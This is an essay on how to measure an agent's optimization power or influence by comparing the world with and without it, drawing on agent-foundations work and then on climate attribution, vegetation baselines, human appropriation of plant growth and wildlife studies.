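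An agent that reasons by proof can do even worse. Suppose it takes the $10 unless it can prove that taking the $5 pays more. Consider the statement "if I take the $5 I get $5, and if I take the $10 I get $0". If the agent found a proof of this, it would take the $5. The first half would then be true, and so would the second, because in logic an "if" statement is true whenever its condition is false. A proof of the statement would therefore make it true. By Löb's theorem, any statement for which one can prove this is itself provable. Given enough time, the agent finds the proof and takes the $5.

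The operation do(X = x) avoids both problems because it replaces the equation for the action and doesn't depend on how likely the action was. But it only works if the model already has a variable for the agent's action, separate from everything else. The controller is that variable for Alexei, while someone has to choose one for Emmy.

### Forgetting the driver

An outside observer who wants a default distribution faces a similar problem. In *Meaning & Agency*, Demski (2023) discusses Yudkowsky's example of a friend driving you to the airport through a city you don't know. You can't predict any single turn, but you can predict that you will arrive. To measure the friend's optimization power, we compare this outcome with a baseline in which the driver turns at random.

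If the route has ten junctions with three exits each, and only one sequence of turns leads to the airport, a random driver gets there once in 59,049 trips on average. The friend therefore scores about 15.8 bits.

Demski objects that this baseline doesn't match anything the passenger believes. The passenger is unsure about each turn but thinks the car will reach the airport whichever way it turns, because the friend knows the way. With those beliefs as the default, arrival is certain and the friend scores 0 bits. To get 15.8 bits, the passenger has to forget the friend's competence while remembering the roads, the car and the location of the airport. Demski suspects that any written procedure for this selective forgetting would need an "agency detector", because we have to identify the agent's boundary before we can forget the agent. He thinks we can use the measure to check a suspected agent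 after the fact, but not to find one.

It is also unclear how much the baseline driver should forget. The city may have put up airport signs at eight of the ten junctions. If the baseline driver follows the signs and guesses only at the other two junctions, they reach the airport one time in nine, and the friend scores about 3.2 bits. The signs could count as part of the roads or as part of the friend's ability to find the airport, which raises the same sort of question as whether the floor plan is part of the robot.

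Demski's point seems decisive against using optimization power to search the world for optimizers. It is a weaker objection when somebody has already picked out a system and wants to know how much difference it makes. We can weigh a person on a bathroom scale even though the scale doesn't tell us where the person ends. The boundary becomes a problem when two people have good reasons for drawing it in different places and get very different scores.

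His own alternative is to avoid forgetting altogether. Alice "endorses" Bob's choice with respect to some goal if, after learning what he chose, she would make the same choice in pursuit of that goal. A passenger who hears that the friend turned left, and concludes that left must be the best way to the airport, endorses the friend's driving. The baseline is what the passenger believes. Endorsement also allows some comparisons. If Alice still endorses Carol's choice after learning Bob's, but would not still endorse Bob's after learning Carol's, she trusts Carol more. This removes the artificial baseline, but it also removes the comparison with a world that lacks the agent, so we can't use Alice's endorsement to work out where the car would have gone without the friend. Alice also still needs to know which event counts as Bob's choice.

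### Whether the default is the whole problem

A reader of *Towards Measures of Optimisation* made a broader complaint, using the example of someone who wants a taco equally in Berkeley and in a desert. Getting one would take far more optimization in the desert, and a measure captures this only if its default distribution makes tacos rarer there. The reader asked how we know that they are rarer, and concluded that figuring out the default is "the entire problem, basically".

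The reader's complaint seems too pessimistic about the desert, where we can count the tacos in places without hungry travellers. That takes some knowledge of deserts, but not a theory of optimization. The complaint is stronger when we don't know what to leave out. If a food truck follows the traveller's expedition, a desert without the traveller may or may not contain the truck, and the chance of a taco depends mostly on whether it does. The reader's "entire problem" is therefore two problems. Estimating probabilities for a described situation is ordinary empirical work, but describing the situation requires a boundary between the system and its world.

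Another reader objected that if you knew everything, nothing would ever be an optimizer, because no outcome would surprise you. MacDermott's reply that the bits measure a difference between two worlds also applies here, since learning more about the actual world can raise the score as well as lower it. The reader may instead have meant that someone who is certain how the world is can't coherently imagine it being different. MacDermott thought this would be an argument against using counterfactuals to define anything, and it didn't convince him.

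This is a good reply to the reader who raised the point, because an engineer can know exactly how a bridge stands up and still correctly say that it would fall without a certain cable. But it doesn't answer Demski or the reader with the taco. Their difficulty is that "without the agent" could refer to several alternatives, not that imagining an alternative is incoherent. MacDermott's suggestion of a controlled experiment doesn't resolve this either, since somebody has to decide what to remove before the experiment begins.

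One participant in the discussion hoped to do without a default by using Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs a full description of a state. An ice cube has a shorter description than the same amount of liquid water, whatever anyone expects. The participant proposed that a system undergoes optimization when the complexity of its state falls. This measures order without drawing a boundary, but a pond that freezes in January becomes simpler in the same way as water in a freezer. We couldn't use the fall in complexity to work out how much ice there would have been without the freezer.

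### Whole systems with no separate optimizer

*The ground of optimization* (Flint, 2020) considers a physically closed system that contains both whatever is doing the work and whatever it works on, instead of looking for the part that does the optimizing. The whole is an optimizing system if it tends to move from a broad set of starting configurations, its basin of attraction, to a much smaller set of target configurations, and still does so when disturbed along the way.

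His first example is a program that computes the square root of 2 by starting with a guess of 1.0 and improving it in small steps. If somebody uses a debugger to overwrite the guess while the program is running, the next steps correct for the change, and the program ends at the same answer. Most programs would crash or give a wrong answer after such an interruption. A team building a house also corrects for changes, since the builders will replace a wall that somebody knocks down overnight. Billiard balls don't correct for changes, so if we move one ball during play, they all come to rest somewhere else.

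Daniel Filan asked whether a bottle cap is an optimizer, since it keeps water in a bottle when the water could be almost anywhere. If the water has a 1 in 1,000 chance of still being in an open bottle next month, a cap that keeps it there awkwardly scores about 10 bits of optimization power. Flint says the capped bottle is not an optimizing system, because the water starts inside and stays inside, so the target set is no smaller than the basin. Also, if we move a water molecule outside, it doesn't go back in.

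This seems the right answer for bottle caps, and Flint reaches it by looking at how the capped bottle responds to disturbances, without imagining the cap removed. Some vagueness remains because he doesn't specify how much smaller than the basin a target set has to be.

Flint uses a tree to show why he treats the system as a whole. He imagines one tree in a sealed block of soil and air, 100 metres on each side. The tree grows towards its full size whether it starts as a seed or a half-grown trunk. It will keep growing if we move soil around, strip leaves or cut off a branch, and it can sprout a new trunk even if we cut it at the base. Flint cannot find a part of the block that optimizes the rest. Natural selection produced the tree, but it doesn't drive this tree's growth inside the block. The DNA is a better candidate, but every cell has its own copy, altering a few copies makes little difference,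 and no copy can do anything without the machinery of the cell and the tree.

If a robot has to move a vase, we can push the vase around and the robot will recover, but if we cut one wire inside the robot, the whole system may fail. Flint calls this system highly dualistic, because we can tell the engine (the robot) from its object (the vase), and calls the tree non-dualistic. Duality is one of three quantities he suggests measuring. The others are robustness, which is how large and how varied a range of disturbances the system can absorb, and retargetability, which is whether a tiny change would send the system towards a different target.

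Filan also pointed out that a person whose liver failed would stop earning money, so one might conclude that the liver is optimizing for money. Flint replies that asking which part is the optimizer is like asking whether the planet or the star does the orbiting. The liver is necessary for earning money, but so are many other things, and the question of which one is the optimizer has no answer in general.

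For the household, we can measure how many disturbances it recovers from by evening, such as spilled toys or a jammed door. That measures the whole household, including the robot, the owner and the floor plan, so we can't read the robot's share from it. We can estimate that share by comparing the system with and without the robot. Flint does this with a ball that rolls to the bottom of a valley. With a capable robot in the valley, the ball also gets past a barrier that would otherwise have stopped it. A commenter on his post proposed defining a capable object by this comparison, as one that turns its surroundings into an optimizing system for some task when we add it. The comparison is again a removal counterfactual. It works for the robot because we can lift the robot out of the valley, but we can't do the same with whatever part of a tree makes it grow.

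The definition is also broad. *Defining optimization*, a research wiki page, notes that there is no accepted formal definition of an optimizing system, and that most attempts include anything with an attractor (a set of states towards which a system settles), such as a ball in a valley. The page accepts this breadth and uses the term "agents" for the more interesting cases. Another commenter on Flint's post objected that the definition would also include spreading bacteria and runaway global warming, and that it leaves out an agent's ability to learn. The breadth is a serious problem for someone trying to identify dangerous AI systems, but less of one for measuring influence, since bacteria certainly have influence.

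### Subtracting the average

Alex Altair, who has worked on formal definitions of optimization, kept Yudkowsky's bits but tried another source for the comparison. His drafts, which he published unfinished, treat the world as a dynamical system, a set of possible states with a fixed rule for how each state leads to the next. Somebody supplies a ranking of the states and a probability for each, so that every state has a score in bits. The counterfactual optimization of a particular history is then the result of three steps:

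1. Work out how many bits the system gained between its starting state and its final state.
2. Choose a set of starting states, run each of them forward for the same length of time, and average the bits they gain.
3. Subtract the average from the first figure.

Subtracting the average gain is meant for systems that would have improved anyway. Suppose boats score more bits the further downstream they get, and the current alone carries the average boat far enough in an hour to gain 1 bit. If a boat with a rower gains 3 bits, subtracting the average leaves 2, which seems a fair figure for the rower. The comparison comes from other boats, so we don't have to imagine this boat without its rower.

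However, the result depends on which starting states we average over. If all the other boats have rowers who are just as good, the average is 3 bits and our rower scores 0. To get 2, we have to choose starting states with a boat, a river and no rower, which means drawing the boundary around the rower after all.

Altair also suggests averaging over all possible starting states. This would avoid the choice, but almost none of those states would contain a river in our example. Flint similarly notes that the vast majority of ways to arrange the atoms in his block of soil and air are a uniform haze of gas. If we rank every state without a boat equally low, the average gain across starting states is close to zero, and the rower gets credit for all 3 bits, including the one that the current supplied. The average is well-defined, but it measures how unusual this history is among all arrangements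 of matter rather than how much the rower added.

### Flipping cells in the Game of Life

Altair's other proposal is to look for the optimizer itself. He works with Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that are each on or off. At every step, a cell that is on stays on if two or three of its eight neighbours are on, and a cell that is off turns on if exactly three are. These rules determine everything that happens, so nothing in the game is labelled as an agent. Some patterns still stand out, such as the glider, a small pattern that travels across the grid, and the glider gun, a larger one that keeps producing gliders.

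To find out how robust a glider gun is, Altair would rank states by the number of gliders they contain. He would flip one cell, run the game for 1,000 steps and count the gliders, then repeat this for every cell. He had not run the experiment, but he expected most flips either to make no difference or to wreck the gun and leave only a random scattering of gliders. He suggests that the optimizer is located in the cells whose flips wreck the gun.

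Altair notes that flipping some blank cells might start a new pattern that drifts in and destroys the gun, like an asteroid. He would not call those blank cells part of the gun, though he accepts that the gun can succeed only if there are no asteroids. He hopes that flipping one cell at a time will mostly prevent this, since making an asteroid usually takes several flips. He also expects a powerful optimizer to defend itself against asteroids, which would make them less of a problem for the test.

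Flipping a cell shows whether the result depends on that cell, but results depend on many things that we wouldn't call the optimizer. The test would count a person's liver as part of the optimizer that earns their money. An asteroid is easy to dismiss because it comes from far away and takes time to arrive, and Altair left himself a note to add a condition about causal connection. Such a condition would not exclude the liver, which is close by and connected.

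The test can also miss an optimizer that has a backup. Suppose two glider guns, far apart and pointing away from each other, each produce about 33 gliders in 1,000 steps. If we only care whether there are at least 30 gliders, no flip that wrecks one gun will matter, because the other still produces enough, so the test finds no optimizer. If we rank states by the exact number of gliders, as Altair does, it finds both guns.

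Altair thinks some optimization is spread out, and his example is life on Earth. If we destroyed all life in any one square mile, the surrounding biosphere would fill it in again over time. He thinks life would recover even if we destroyed nearly all of it, though this would take longer. He concludes that evolution is a non-localized optimizer, because it survives the loss of any particular region.

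This example shows why adding up the effects of local removals fails for such systems. Each square mile has a score near zero, since life returns to any one we clear, so the total for all of them is also close to zero. Yet clearing all of them at once would change almost everything. Adding up the scores for a car and its parts gave too high a total, because removing any one part stopped the car. The score for a whole may therefore be far above or far below the sum of its parts' scores, depending on whether the parts can replace one another.

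### Whether a system would adapt

Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, identify agents by experimentally changing the consequences of a system's actions while leaving the system in place. They define an agent as a system that would change its behavior if its actions had different effects. They contrast a rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe with a firm that sets its prices to maximize profit. The rock would stay the same size if the pipe were wider, but the firm would change its prices if it learned that customers had become more sensitive to price.

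"Discovering Agents" gives the example of a mouse that starts in the middle of three squares in a row and chooses to go left or right. Because of some ice, it ends up where it intended 75% of the time and on the opposite side otherwise. The cheese is on the right with probability 90% and otherwise on the left. Going right therefore gets the cheese 70% of the time (0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1), and going left gets it 30% of the time. If somebody swaps the cheese probabilities and the mouse has a chance to learn this, it will start going left.

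To represent this, they give each variable in the causal model a second variable, its mechanism, which determines how the first responds to its causes. The mechanism for the mouse's position is the slipperiness of the ice, and the mechanism for its choice is its decision rule. Ordinary causal models usually assume that changing one mechanism leaves the others unchanged. Here the decision rule changes when the ice or the cheese does, and an algorithm uses this dependence to identify the choice as a decision and the cheese as its objective.

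The test separates two kinds of influence that a removal counterfactual combines. Our robot tidies the room and scratches the floor, and removing it would change both. If its wheels stopped leaving scratches, the robot would behave as before, so the scratches are incidental. Whether it aims at tidiness depends on whether it would change its route if the old one no longer got the room tidy. But the test doesn't measure how much tidier the robot makes the room. To measure that, we have to change the robot's behaviour, for instance by freezing its responses, and watch the room.

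This definition also doesn't settle where an agent ends. A thermostat already on the wall will not adapt if somebody rewires the heater to cool the room, so by this definition it is not an agent. But its designers would have built it differently had they known the heater would cool the room, so the thermostat together with the process that created it is an agent. Kenton and colleagues say that for many systems that learn by trial and error, the training process is likewise an agent, while the finished policy generally is not, because it no longer changes.

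They regard this as an insight into simple agents, whose goal-directedness often comes from whatever made them. This seems right, but it makes removal harder. A thermostat is easy to take off the wall, but removing it along with its design process might mean removing every thermostat of that model, or the company that designed it.

Kenton and colleagues criticize Flint for leaving open which part of an optimizing system is the agent. Their algorithm does better, but only after someone has divided the world into variables and agreed on a procedure for measuring and setting each one. If "the choice" is a total of unlike parts, the effect of setting it is ambiguous, as it is for total cholesterol.

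### Choosing a frame

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* that this dependence cannot be removed. They start from a common account of agency, in which a system has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts its behaviour to pursue that goal. They argue that each of these four conditions can only be judged against a prior commitment, and they call the four commitments together a reference frame.

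- **Boundary:** Niels Bohr gave the example of a person holding a stick, which might count as part of the person or part of their surroundings, depending on the activity. A learning program that runs on a neural network could include the whole network or only its last few layers. Abel and colleagues cite a proof by Nan Jiang that important quantities, including the best policy, can change with this choice.
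- **Source of action:** A wall that falls when a wrecking ball hits it didn't originate the fall. Deciding this in a causal model depends on which variables the model contains, as Kenton and colleagues themselves acknowledge.
- **Goal:** A broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20°C could have the goal of setting it to 20°C. A rock could have the goal of rolling downhill. We need some principle to exclude goals like these.
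- **Adaptation:** A fixed rule that gives different outputs for different inputs is adaptive if any change in output counts. It is not adaptive if only a change in the rule counts.

Abel and colleagues call their argument purely philosophical and leave a formal definition of frames, and a proof, to later work. They also describe the choice of frame as arbitrary, which seems too strong. Speed depends on a frame of reference too, but physicists still treat it as meaningful, partly because they have exact rules for converting it from one frame to another. Agency has no such rules yet. Abel and colleagues mention one possible principle for choosing a frame, following the philosopher Daniel Dennett, which is to prefer the frame most useful for predicting and explaining what the system does.

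Here is what a choice of boundary does to the robot's score, with invented probabilities:

| What counts as the robot | What else goes when we remove it | Chance of a tidy room without it | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| The machine | Nothing | 1 in 2 | 1 bit |
| The machine and the owner's morning routine | Her habit of clearing the cables | 1 in 4 | 2 bits |
| The machine and the maker's server | The floor plans for every customer's home | 1 in 2 | 1 bit |

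Each row gives a definite score. The last row matches the first for this room but would differ greatly if the outcome were the tidiness of all the customers' homes. Someone who reports 2 bits and someone who reports 1 may therefore agree on every fact, as long as both say what they counted as the robot.

A natural boundary would leave less choice about where a system ends. One candidate is the Markov blanket, a set of variables that screens a system off from the rest of the world, so that once we know the state of the blanket, we learn nothing more about the outside by looking inside. The philosopher Andy Clark argues in *How to Knit Your Own Markov Blanket* that, for living things, this picks out "neither a unique nor a stationary boundary". *When is an action caused from within* (2019), a study of the causes of actions in simulated creatures, started from a fixed list of the elements that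 made up each creature. It noted that a fuller account of agency would need a way to work out that list, and suggested looking for highly integrated groups of elements within a larger network.

*A Matter of Time* (2026) proposes a theory of biological agency based on what a system rebuilds. Living things contain structures that constrain the processes inside them. These structures wear out, and the organism regenerates each one over a characteristic time. On this account, a system is autonomous if it regenerates its own constraints from within while exchanging matter with its surroundings. To be an agent, it must also anticipate events and adjust how it interacts with its environment. Every such claim is relative to a stated scale, and the theory is meant to be falsifiable.

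This gives us a reason to draw some boundaries and not others. We have better grounds for saying that a cell ends at the membrane it rebuilds than for saying that our robot ends at its casing, which a factory made and a technician repairs. But the answer may change with the timescale. Over an hour, an organism's skeleton is as fixed as the ground it stands on, but over years the organism rebuilds it. Even a boundary that everyone accepts only tells us what to remove. If we clear a square mile of forest, we may know exactly which organisms we removed, but the default still depends on whether we look the next morning or after the forest has grown back.

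## Humanity removed from the Earth

A cleared forest looks different the next morning and a century later, and so would an Earth without people. It also matters when the people go. Someone who imagines the Earth "without humanity" could mean that:

- people vanish today and leave behind everything they have built and changed;
- people never existed;
- people exist, but one of their effects is missing, such as their greenhouse gas emissions.

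In *The World Without Us* (2007), the journalist Alan Weisman imagined everyone vanishing at once. In his account, New York's subway tunnels flood within days because nobody runs the pumps. Dams eventually break, reactors have no operators to keep them cool, and livestock have to survive without care. Aerosols, fine particles that come largely from burning fuel and cool the planet by reflecting sunlight, would wash out of the air within weeks, while much of the carbon dioxide would stay for centuries. A few years after everyone vanished, the Earth would therefore probably be warmer than if they had stayed.

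If people had never existed, the Earth would be cooler, but it is hard to say by how much. The climate scientist William Ruddiman argued in 2003 that farmers began to raise carbon dioxide and methane levels thousands of years ago and warmed the planet by about 0.8 °C before the industrial era. Many of his colleagues dispute this and attribute the early rise in carbon dioxide mainly to natural causes. It is also unclear who would be living on the Earth instead. Neanderthals were still in Europe when *Homo sapiens* arrived, and nobody knows whether they would have survived, or taken up farming, if our species had never evolved. As with Pearl's taxi drivers, the answer depends on what replaces the thing we remove.

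Researchers who model a world without humanity almost always remove one human effect and leave the people in place. Their models have a variable for that effect but none for humanity.

### The temperature without human forcings

Climate scientists call something a forcing if it changes the Earth's energy balance from outside the climate system. Changes in the sun and volcanic eruptions are natural forcings. Human forcings include greenhouse gases, aerosols, ozone, aircraft contrails and changes in land use. The climate also varies without any forcing, as when the Pacific warms during an El Niño.

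To separate these influences, researchers calculate the temperature curve that each group of forcings would produce. They then scale the curves until their sum fits the thermometer record as well as possible, allowing for the climate's own variation. The scaled human curves give the human contribution. Forster, Walsh and colleagues (2026), in *Indicators of Global Climate Change 2025*, averaged the results of three such methods. One combines the temperature record with estimates of the forcings, and the other two combine it with simulations from large climate models. Here are their estimates for 2025, relative to the average for 1850–1900:

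| Cause | Contribution in 2025 | Likely range |
|---|---|---|
| Greenhouse gases | +1.63 °C | 1.1 to 2.1 |
| Other human forcings, mostly aerosols | −0.26 °C | −0.8 to 0.2 |
| All human forcings | +1.37 °C | 1.1 to 1.7 |
| Natural forcings | +0.04 °C | −0.1 to 0.2 |

The observed warming was 1.39 °C, so people caused essentially all of it. Human-caused warming is growing by 0.27 °C a decade and will reach 1.5 °C around 2030 at that rate.

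The table gives a different answer for each removal. Without any human forcings, 2025 would have been 1.37 °C cooler. Without the greenhouse gases but with the aerosols, it would have been 1.63 °C cooler, and without the aerosols and the other smaller forcings it would have been 0.26 °C warmer. These figures add up because the temperature responds to each forcing in nearly the same way whether or not the others are present. The effects of the robot and the heating did not add up in this way, since the heating mattered only when the robot was gone. Because the climate effects are additive, the ambiguity of "human influence on temperature" does little harm, provided that the speaker names the forcings.

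The estimates also leave some human influence in the baseline. They use the 1850–1900 average as the pre-industrial climate, although Forster and colleagues note that a little warming probably occurred between 1750 and 1850. They would miss any warming caused by early farmers too. If Ruddiman were right, a world in which people never existed would be about 2.2 °C cooler than 2025, rather than 1.4 °C.

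Emissions figures depend on which emissions and removals are attributed to people rather than nature. Forests grow faster when the air contains more carbon dioxide, and so absorb more of it. National inventories attribute this extra absorption to people wherever the forest is on managed land. The global accounts that the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN's climate science body, has used attribute it to nature. Total emissions for 2023 come to 56.3 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent in the global accounts and 45.7 billion in the inventories, and most of the gap comes from this choice. Although both accounts cover the same forests, land use over the past decade emitted about 5 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year by the global method and absorbed 3.8 billion by the inventory method.

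### One heatwave in two worlds

People often want to know whether climate change caused a particular heatwave or flood. In 2004, Peter Stott, Dáithí Stone and Myles Allen published a study of the European summer of 2003 that set the pattern for much later work. It goes roughly like this:

1. Define the event, for example a summer in which a region's average temperature is at least as high as the one observed.
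2. Run a climate model many times with all the forcings of the real world, starting each run from a slightly different state. The share of runs in which the event occurs is the probability p₁.
3. Run the model again with natural forcings only, so that greenhouse gases and aerosols stay at pre-industrial levels. If the model takes sea temperatures as given, subtract the estimated human warming from them as well. The share of these runs in which the event occurs is p₀.
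4. Divide p₁ by p₀ to get the probability ratio. Many studies also report the fraction of attributable risk, which is 1 − p₀/p₁.

Suppose the event occurs in 40 of 1,000 runs with all forcings and in 10 of 1,000 with natural forcings only. The probability ratio is 4 and the fraction of attributable risk is 75%. Stott, Stone and Allen judged it very likely that human influence had at least doubled the risk of a summer as hot as 2003. Researchers can compare the runs with all forcings to the weather of recent decades, but they have no such record for the natural runs, so they have to assume that a model that simulates the present well also simulates a world without human influence well.

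Yudkowsky's formula gives this imaginary heatwave −log₂(0.01), or about 6.6 bits. About 4.6 of those bits are luck, because the heatwave had only a 4% chance even with human influence. The remaining 2 bits are the logarithm of the probability ratio and measure the difference that people made. Luck played almost no part in the robot's score because a working robot nearly always left the room tidy. Nobody was aiming for a heatwave, so the 2 bits measure influence rather than optimization.

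The ratio also depends on how the researchers define the event. Suppose summer temperatures follow a bell curve and warming moves the whole curve up by one standard deviation. The same shift makes a summer at least two standard deviations above the old average about 7 times as likely, and one at least three above it about 17 times as likely.

A disagreement over the Russian heatwave of 2010 had a similar source. Randall Dole and colleagues concluded that it was mainly natural, while Stefan Rahmstorf and Dim Coumou estimated a probability of about 80% that Moscow's July heat record would not have been set without warming. Friederike Otto and colleagues showed in 2012 that the two conclusions were compatible, because warming accounted for only a small part of the heatwave's intensity but made a heatwave of that size about three times as likely.

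A natural-forcings world still contains nearly everything else that people have done. Studies differ over whether they restore the old forests and grasslands, but none removes the people, so the world has eight billion people who have not altered the atmosphere. No plausible history leads there. This is no objection, since an ideal intervention does not have to be feasible, but it limits what we can conclude. Estimating deaths by multiplying the extra heat by today's population holds fixed the population and the number of air conditioners, both of which depend partly on fossil fuels. The result measures the effect of the emissions through heat, not what would have happened to those people in an economy that had never burned coal.

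### Holding the weather fixed

Kevin Trenberth, John Fasullo and Theodore Shepherd proposed in 2015 taking the weather pattern behind an event as given and asking how warming changed its effects, which became known as the storyline approach. Researchers simulate the storm that occurred, then simulate it again with the same winds but cooler seas and drier air. Air can hold about 7% more water vapour for each degree Celsius of warming. If a storm dropped 300 mm of rain and rainfall changes in proportion to moisture, the same storm in a world 1 °C cooler would have dropped about 280 mm, so warming added about 20 mm. In a real storm, the extra moisture can also release heat that strengthens the storm, so the addition may be larger.

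The case for the storyline approach is that climate models agree much better about temperature and moisture than about how winds will change. A very rare weather pattern might also appear in none of the runs, which would make the probability ratio zero divided by zero, but a storyline can still explain why this particular storm was so wet.

Otto and several co-authors, Stott and Allen among them, objected in 2016 that warming may also change how often the pattern occurs. If a flood needs a certain pattern, then

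probability of flood = probability of pattern × probability of flood given the pattern

Suppose that warming halves the chance of a weather pattern from 10% to 5%, but raises the chance of a flood when the pattern occurs from 20% to 30%. Someone who holds the pattern fixed will find that warming made the flood 1.5 times as likely. But the overall probability of a flood with this pattern has fallen from 2% to 1.5%, so warming has made such floods only 0.75 times as likely.

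Both calculations are correct, but they measure different effects. Holding the winds fixed excludes any effect warming could have on the flood through the winds and keeps its effect through moisture. A town deciding how high to build its flood wall needs the overall probability. Someone asking how much of the water in the streets came from warming can use the storyline. The philosopher Elisabeth Lloyd and the historian Naomi Oreskes added in 2018 that the probability method is designed to avoid overstating human influence and so runs a greater risk of understating it. This seems fair where the models cannot simulate the relevant winds, since a finding of "no detectable change" may then only reflect a poor model. But the critics are right that a list of storylines will make warming look worse than it is if the patterns that produce floods are becoming rarer.

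An estimate can condition on more or less of the weather. Forster and colleagues, for example, took the actual state of the Pacific and the Atlantic as given when they estimated how unusual the temperature of 2025 was. They found that a year like 2025 had about a one in four chance at the current level of human-caused warming.

### The forest that would stand there

The German botanist Reinhold Tüxen introduced potential natural vegetation, a removal counterfactual for plants, in 1956. *Global mapping of potential natural vegetation* defines it as the plant cover that would be present if it were in equilibrium with the climate and other environmental controls and nobody managed the land. A botanist might map a wheat field in lowland Germany as beech forest.

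Critics doubt that such a map has a definite meaning. If a farmer abandons the field, what grows there depends on which seeds arrive first, how many deer live nearby and how much fertilizer is left in the soil. A beech forest takes centuries to mature, and by then the climate will have changed. In *The concept of potential natural vegetation*, Chiarucci, Araujo and colleagues (2010) argued that such vegetation is impossible to model, partly because of problems with its definition and partly because of how ecosystems change. They urged particular caution in places where people have lived for a long time.

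Loidi, del Arco and colleagues (2010), in *Understanding properly the `potential natural vegetation' concept*, replied that nobody had ever intended potential natural vegetation as a prediction of what would dominate an area if human influence were removed. Tüxen had asked his readers to imagine the mature vegetation appearing all at once, which leaves out the centuries of growth and any change in climate. On this reading, the map describes what the site could support as it is now, including the fertilizer in the soil. This answers the charge of bad forecasting, but it also means that the map does not give the default for a world without people, although many researchers use it that way.

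Even as a description of sites, potential natural vegetation needs a list of species that may grow there. *Global mapping of potential natural vegetation* distinguishes three versions. One allows only living native species, another adds native species that have died out, and the third allows any species, including introduced ones. The black locust, a North American tree that people planted across Europe, now spreads there without help. It would stay in Europe if people vanished today, but it would not have arrived if they had never existed. The version with introduced species therefore suits a world people have just left, while the version with extinct species suits a world that never had them. The version with only living native species matches neither, since it keeps the extinctions people caused but removes the introductions.

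*Potential replacement vegetation* (1998) changes the question by proposing to map the vegetation that would be in balance with a stated kind of management, such as mowing twice a year, and with outside influences such as air pollution. Each habitat then has a series of potential vegetations, one for each kind, frequency and intensity of management. This is like asking a doctor which drug will lower a patient's cholesterol. *Far from Naturalness* takes a more relaxed position, treating potential natural vegetation as one of several reasonable outcomes for a place and as the best available description of what could plausibly grow there. That seems sensible for a rough comparison, such as whether today's woods have a simpler structure than they otherwise would, but it gives less support to a claim about which trees would grow on a particular hillside.

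The choice of what to leave in can determine which changes count as human. *Human disturbance caused stronger influences on global vegetation change than climate change* describes a method that attributes changes in potential vegetation to climate, and attributes the difference between those changes and changes in actual vegetation to people. The method separates the effects of land management from those of climate, but because people have caused essentially all of the recent warming, most of the change it attributes to climate may be human influence too.

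### How much plant growth people take

Net primary production is the amount of living matter that plants make from carbon dioxide in a year, beyond what they use themselves. Ecologists measure how much of it people take with the human appropriation of net primary production. They subtract the growth that remains in ecosystems after harvest from the growth that would occur without land use. The difference consists of the harvest and the change in growth caused by converting land to other uses.

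Matej, Weidinger and colleagues (2025), in *A global land-use data cube 1992–2020*, put the potential growth for 2020 at 62.3 billion tonnes of carbon. Harvesting removed or killed 10.3 billion tonnes and land conversion caused the loss of another 1.4 billion, for a total of 11.7 billion tonnes, or 19% of the potential. The share is 68% on cropland, 15% on grazing land and 11% in managed forests. By region, it ranges from 13% in Russia and Central Asia to 36% in Europe.

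Asian cropland shows why the two parts have to stay separate. Without land use, its plants would grow by about 2.8 billion tonnes of carbon a year. Irrigation, fertilizer and multiple harvests raise this to 4.0 billion. People take 3.0 billion of that, which is more than the land would grow without them, and leave 1.0 billion. Appropriation is therefore 2.8 − 1.0 = 1.8 billion tonnes, or 63%. *Land potential assessment and trend-analysis using 2000–2021 FAPAR monthly time-series* notes that managed land can be far more productive than a "natural" landscape, so growth above the potential does not necessarily mean the land has recovered.

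Worldwide, people have reduced plant growth by about 2% and the plant growth left for other creatures by 19%. Both figures compare the Earth with the same imagined world without people, and they differ only in the outcome measured.

That world, again, lacks only one human effect, land use. Matej and colleagues define potential growth as the growth without land use "but with current climate", and they take it from a vegetation model driven by historical climate data, so the warming stays in. Roux, Kaufmann and colleagues (2023) explain in *Product level dataset on embodied human appropriation of net primary production* that the baseline is the productivity of potential natural vegetation. The objections to that concept therefore apply here as well, though they seem to have less force. If beech and oak forests grow at similar rates, we can estimate the total without knowing which one would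 replace the wheat field.

The estimate has weaker parts. It assumes that managed forests grow exactly as fast as untouched ones, and that people appropriate five-sixths of the potential growth on built-up land. A different vegetation model would also give a different figure for potential growth.

Researchers have used such figures to judge how far people have damaged ecosystems. *Breaching planetary boundaries* (Stenzel, Ben Uri and colleagues, 2025) simulated the world's vegetation for every year since 1600 and combined appropriation with a measure of ecological disruption. It found that people have pushed 60% of the land area past a local safe limit and put 38% at high risk of degradation. The researchers set the limits by comparison with other indicators of ecosystem health, so the percentages depend on that choice as well as on the imagined world.

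### Where the mammals would live

In 2015, Søren Faurby and Jens-Christian Svenning estimated where more than 5,700 species of mammal would live today if people had never influenced them, including species that have died out since the last ice age began. They had to infer the ranges of extinct species from fossils. Africa now has by far the greatest variety of large mammals, but in their estimate parts of the Americas would be at least as rich, because mammoths, ground sloths and many other large animals would still live there.

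Including extinct species in the maps assumes that people caused the extinctions. Some researchers attribute at least part of the losses to the changing climate, and if a species would have died out anyway, including it overstates human influence. The maps also show where animals could live under the present climate, so they leave out hunting, farming and other pressures on mammals but keep the atmosphere as people have changed it.

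### A few weeks with fewer people

In early 2020, governments confined much of the world's population to their homes to slow the spread of COVID-19. Roads, fields and towns remained, so ecologists could separate the effects of people's movement on wildlife from the effects of their buildings. Tucker, Schipper and colleagues (2023), in *Behavioral responses of terrestrial mammals to COVID-19 lockdowns*, gathered satellite tracking data on 2,300 mammals of 43 species. They compared each animal's movements from the start of the local lockdown until 15 May 2020 with those in the same weeks of 2019.

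They measured how far the animals travelled in an hour and in ten days, and how close they stayed to roads. On average, neither typical distances nor distance to roads changed. Changes appeared in the longest journeys and in certain places:

- The longest one-hour movements were 12% shorter, perhaps because animals had less need to flee from people.
- Where lockdowns were strictest, the longest ten-day movements were 73% longer.
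- Where lockdowns were moderately strict, those movements were between 22% and 72% shorter.
- In areas that people use heavily, animals were on average 36% closer to roads.

Strict and moderate lockdowns may have had opposite results because, under moderate restrictions, people who could not go to work or to a restaurant often went to the park. In some places with such restrictions, the use of green spaces rose by as much as 350%, so deer may have encountered more people than before. We therefore can't estimate the effect of removing everyone by scaling up the effect of some people staying at home.

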